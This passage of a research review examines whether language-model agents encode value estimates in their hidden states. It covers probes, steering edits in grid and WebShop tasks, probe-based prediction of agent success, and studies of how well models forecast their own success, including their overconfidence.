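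Even when a probe is perfect, the direction it reads can differ from the direction in which the hidden state moves when the value changes. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $h_1 = v + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is something unrelated. The probe has to compute $h_1 - h_2$ to recover $v$, but when the value rises by 1, only $h_1$ changes. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to $h_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $h_2$, which a rise in value alone would never do. If the policy uses only $h_1$, this edit has half the effect of a real rise of 1 in the value.

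Luo and colleagues gradually strengthened each edit and measured how much it shifted the log-probability of the favoured action relative to the alternative. The edit along the probe's direction had little effect at any layer. Enlarging it to the size of the NVT edit helped at some layers, but with no consistent pattern. NVT had a more consistent effect, mostly in later layers. Random edits of the same size and a shuffled version of NVT did not reproduce this effect, so it depends on the edit's direction, not only its size.

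A controller then used the probe to choose an action and NVT to push the model towards it. The outcome measures were the success rate in the grid and the average reward in WebShop.

| Environment | Model | Attempts | Without steering | With steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
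| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

All six outcomes improved, but only two gains are clearly larger than chance would explain. If we treat the runs as independent, the gains of the 7B model in the grid and the 32B model in WebShop are each nearly three standard errors, and the other four are each less than one and a half. The WebShop figures cover only attempts with at least one choice between several products. Over all 1,502 tasks, the unsteered 32B model averaged 0.293.

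The controls with random and shuffled edits apply only to the model's preferences between actions, not to these outcomes. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the edge with the probe's best legal move. If the unsteered agents could make such moves, part of the gain comes from this rule. The controller also depends on outside information, because the probe learned from a path-finding algorithm in the grid and from thousands of continuations in WebShop. So the gains show that the readout is useful, but not that the model could have made the same corrections unaided.

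### Does the model compute a value?

A probe might compute the value itself from simpler information in the hidden state. Luo and colleagues recovered the whole 25-cell map from the hidden state in 72 to 80 percent of grid states, and on such a small map a weighted sum of cells might approximate path lengths fairly well. The comparison with the obstacle-blind baseline rules out the simplest version of this objection, because the probe still ranked moves correctly where the agent had to take a detour. A similar probe predicted the distance to the goal from every cell, with lower error in middle and later layers.

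A better check would apply the same linear formula to the printed map, without the language model. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a control task to limit such artefacts, and treats a successful probe as evidence only that a linear formula can recover the information.

In WebShop, the probe may detect how well a product matches the instruction, which the baseline measures only by shared words. A good match would usually predict a high reward, even if the model made no forecast of what it would do after the click. The true value also depends on that later behaviour. The 32B model bought something in only about half of its attempts, so it could receive no reward even after finding a perfect product. The experiment does not separate information about the product from a forecast of the agent's own behaviour.

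The grid has a different problem, because its target is not a value under the agent's policy. With a reward of -1 per step, the target would be the value under an optimal policy on a map where every unseen cell is free. For an agent that often walks in circles, a move that shortens the path may barely change its chance of success. Many detours are also harmless with 24 steps on such a small grid. The grid results are evidence that the models often fail to take a short route that a probe can recover from their hidden states, but not that the models ignore estimates of their own success.

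WebShop uses the right kind of value, but the estimates contain sampling error. This error probably does not cause the imbalance in the results. When there are two products, labeling mistakes can change whether the probe or the policy counts as right, but not how often they disagree. For the 7B model, they disagreed in 52 percent of cases, and the probe was right in 84 percent of those. Random mistakes would push that figure towards 50 percent, so the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower. The percentages don't show how much reward the agent lost, and some of the "worse" choices may have been worse by only 0.01. The values also come from sampled continuations, while the choice being judged was always the model's most likely action, so they are values under a slightly different policy.

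The steering controls answer the objection that any strong disturbance would change the agent's choice, but they do not show that NVT edits only a value. Changing a cell from free to blocked also changes the map and may change how the model prepares its next move, so an edit could push the agent directly towards an action. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate value information. Still, the results suggest that the policy responds somewhat to value-related changes, so it may use this information weakly rather than not at all.

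The WebShop test also covers only clicks on products. It excludes searches, going back and buying, although Luo and colleagues attribute the 32B model's low reward partly to long browsing that ended without a purchase. The test measures information available before any reasoning. The two Qwen models had no separate reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS ran at its lowest effort setting, so a model that reasons at length might make better use of the information in its hidden states.

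### Predicting success from hidden states

Other researchers have used probes to predict whether a whole attempt will succeed, which is closer to a state value. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent's attempt would fail, using 800 attempts for each of three small models in two environments. For Qwen2.5-7B in the crafting game TextCraft, the AUROC was 0.86 after a single round. Stopping attempts that seemed likely to fail saved 60 percent of the generated tokens, with a target of keeping 90 percent of successful attempts. Predictions based only on simple signs from the agent's behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities, saved fewer tokens.

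*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied 22,714 attempts by two coding agents. Its probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.5.

These scores compare attempts at different tasks, so a probe can do well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task. This predictor uses only $V^\pi(s_0)$ for each task and no information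 about what happened during the attempt.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained probes on part of the data from Silva and colleagues, using hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict the final outcome. When they compared attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was only 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, their data ruled out values of about 0.554 or more. This suggests that early predictions of success mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. It doesn't contradict the finding about whether the current code passes its tests, which is a different target. Ruan and colleagues' savings could still be real, but many may come from abandoning hard tasks.

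A weak result within tasks doesn't prove that the hidden states lack an accurate value either. Early in a long attempt, there may be little to know. Suppose an agent's chance of success starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4 after five turns. A monitor that knew the exact value would rank a success above a failure with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6) = 0.60.$$

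Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping attempts after five turns would help only if the monitor had a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. No monitor could reach that level in this example. Their other results are consistent with information arriving gradually. For agents built on Llama 3 models, the AUROC of a behaviour-based predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

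### Asking the agent for a forecast

A developer can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 software tasks. A second copy of the model read each attempt after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps and estimated the chance of success. The estimates distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

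Claude's average forecast also fell during the attempts, from 0.58 to 0.37 and then 0.17, although it solved 27 percent of the tasks. The forecasts fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Exact success probabilities shouldn't show a large predictable fall. The test is only approximate here, because the checkpoints depend on each attempt's final length.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them after every tool call to forecast whether they would succeed. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step.

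In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high. This is almost the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found, since here the models acted on their estimates but the estimates were poor. Both results can be true, because deciding whether to take a contract right after stating a probability is much easier than using an unstated value to choose each step.

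Training can improve stated forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B write a confidence $c$ after each action and rewarded it with $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. Since the model states its confidence after choosing an action, the target is the action value under its own policy.

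On recorded attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (another text game) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. But a predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. Step number helps because failed attempts often run to the step limit, so most late steps belong to failures. After Hathidara adjusted for both factors, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

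The untrained model's hidden states may contain more information than its forecasts do. Ruan and colleagues' probe reached 0.815 for the same model in ALFWorld, although the prompts and attempts differed and both scores combine easy and hard tasks.

Hathidara also trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. The ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task did not measurably improve in ALFWorld but improved slightly in TextWorld. The agent's success rate in ALFWorld stayed at about 20 percent despite the more accurate forecasts.
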